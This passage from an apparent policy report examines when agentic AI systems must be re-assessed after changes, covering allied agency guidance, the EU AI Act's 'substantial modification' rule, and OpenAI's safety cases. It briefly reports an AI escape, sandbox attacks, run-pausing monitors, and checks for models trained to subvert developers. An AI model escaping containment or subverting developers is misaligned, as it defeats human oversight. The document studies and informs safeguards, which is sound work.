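On 30 April 2026, the US National Security Agency joined the Australian Signals Directorate and others in releasing *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, a guide to understanding and reducing the risks of agentic AI (NSA, 2026). The announcement from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also lists the cyber agencies of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom (CISA, 2026). The guide groups the risks under privilege, design and configuration, behavior, structure, and accountability, according to ExecutiveGov's *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*.

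Subagents come up mainly as a problem of visibility and accountability. *What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, a blog post from the authorization vendor Permit.io, says the guidance warns about agents that start subagents and follow delegation chains operators can't always see. Strategic Partnerships' *Federal cybersecurity officials urge safeguards for agentic AI deployment* likewise links subagents and obscured delegation chains to actions that are hard to audit. Both accounts are second-hand, and Permit.io sells products for this problem, but they agree that delegation can be hard to trace.

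That point weakens any rule that relies on someone reporting a change. If the company's operators can't see that a test subagent has started a helper, they won't know that the search of 16 states no longer covers the system. A duty to check again can't do much good unless they have a monitor that records each new subagent.

The guidance also supports a review after even a small addition, such as a new tool. Bloomberg Government's *Cybersecurity Agencies Worldwide Warn About Agentic AI Risks* (2026) quotes its warning that every component of an agentic system "widens the attack surface". However, the title is misleading, because the agencies issued guidance that private companies have no legal duty to follow.

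### "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act creates a legal duty to re-check, but only for high-risk AI systems. These are systems for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and safety components of certain regulated products, among others. Before such a system goes on the market or into service, its provider must complete a conformity assessment to determine whether it meets the Act's requirements. The requirements include risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

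Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this term, and its definition amounts to the following condition:

`not planned in the first assessment ∧ (affects compliance ∨ changes the intended purpose)`

A provider can therefore avoid a new assessment by planning a change and including it in the initial assessment. Article 43(4) explicitly covers systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation, which must also explain how the system will continue to comply.

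This exception resembles Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope, the list of changes after which a grant can remain valid. But the Act does not require a proof that the planned changes are safe in every order and combination, so a provider could overlook compositional drift. It is also unclear whether an agent "continues to learn" in the Act's sense if it saves memories but its underlying model does not change.

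The build agent probably isn't high-risk, since writing and testing code is not a listed use. Giving it a new tool would then require no new assessment under Article 43(4), even if the tool leaked the signing key. The answer could change if the company also used the agent to assign work to programmers according to their past behavior, because the Act lists this kind of task allocation as a high-risk use. Suppose the company built the agent itself, completed the first assessment, and then made one of these changes:

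| Change | Planned and assessed? | Likely effect | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename "run tests" to "test" | No | None | No |
| Update the runner within limits described in the documentation | Yes | Covered by the first assessment | No |
| Install a runner that exchanges data with an outside service | No | May weaken protection against attacks | Probably |
| Add a tool that recommends which programmers to dismiss | No | Changes the intended purpose | Yes |

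Adding a tool does not automatically count, and a change to what an existing tool does can count. The legal test also differs from the company's three properties. The upload breaks P2 if the signing key can leave the network, but a lawyer would still have to link that leak to one of the Act's requirements, most likely cybersecurity.

For most listed uses, the provider assesses the system itself and initially decides whether a change is substantial, though authorities can later challenge that decision. If an independent assessor, called a notified body, has certified the system's technical documentation, the provider must tell that body about any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether the change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

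Under Article 25, a business that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties if the system remains high-risk. This could matter for agents because customers can add tools without changing the model or the harness they bought.

These duties do not yet apply. The Act originally set August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products. A later law postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, Article 43(4) does not require providers to repeat an assessment, but they can use the definition of substantial modification to prepare.

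### OpenAI's position on safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments. A change in the system or the context can undermine the argument, so someone has to revise it.

After the July attack on Hugging Face and a further escape in September, OpenAI proposed something similar for training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful behavior. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those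 in aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines address alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the proposed safeguards:

- Intermediate versions of the model attack the sandbox and every service that the model could reach during training, including internet caches, so that staff can find and close gaps.
- A live monitoring system alerts an on-call employee to misaligned actions and can pause the run automatically.
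- Storage that nobody can overwrite keeps the agents' transcripts, so that investigators can rely on them.

According to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, several senior managers should review each safety case, and each should be able to veto the training run. They include a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers responsible for a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent safety alert within a set time, the run should pause automatically.

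OpenAI commits to less in the September post than the word "required" suggests. The post presents early guidelines that OpenAI had begun to apply and expected to revise. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company, so they would not require a new safety case when a deployed build agent is connected to a new tool.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI states that it has introduced safety cases as a process, and that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use or from internal to external use. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Moving to a new stage is a useful trigger for review because it gives a model broader access even if the model itself stays the same. However, this trigger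 would not catch a new tool added within one stage.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi considers the September guidelines a large improvement if OpenAI fully implements them, but doubts that following all of them would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, because the people named in the guidelines all come from one level of management. He would count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. That seems right for a check after a change, since a blocked attempt may be the first evidence that the model now behaves differently.

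In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors, whose work is meant to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine, among other claims, whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers and whether OpenAI could detect such behavior. Apollo will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. thezvi objects that OpenAI had earlier pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees, and that this arrangement gives them less. Even with full access, a four-month assessment could go out of date when OpenAI trains or deploys its next model.

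### Whether any of these rules require a formal proof

None of the binding rules requires formal verification by default after a change. They rely mainly on documents, expert judgment and tests.

| Rule | Trigger | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-4 | A planned change to a system | Analysis before the change; verification of affected controls afterwards at moderate or high impact | The organization |
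| SP 800-37 | A significant change | Possible reauthorization, based on assessments of the affected controls | The authorizing official |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | A substantial modification of a high-risk system | A new conformity assessment | The provider or, for some systems, a notified body |
| OpenAI's internal process | Continuing a frontier training run or moving a model to the next stage | Safety documentation and review | OpenAI's managers, with possible board oversight |

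Federal assessors can examine documents, interview staff or test the system. The EU AI Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they set beforehand. Such thresholds are suitable for measuring how often an agent assigns work unfairly, but they are a poor substitute for P2, which must hold in every run.

SP 800-53 does contain stricter options. AC-25 requires a reference monitor with the three qualities Anderson wanted in 1972, and two additions to control SA-17 come close to his two conditions for certifying a system. Under SA-17(1), a developer writes a formal model of the security policy and proves that the model is consistent and sufficient. Under SA-17(3), the developer shows that a formal specification agrees with that model and that the implementation agrees with the specification, using proof where feasible. An agency can include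 these controls in a contract, but NIST's standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems include none of the three.

This caution is understandable, since a general duty to prove every change safe would be hard to meet for an agent that uses closed-source tools. A narrower duty seems more practical. An agency could require a policy comparison whenever someone edits an agent's permissions, and a new model check whenever a change adds a route for data. It could use both results in its CM-4 analysis. On a moderate- or high-impact system, it would still have to verify the affected controls on the real machines.
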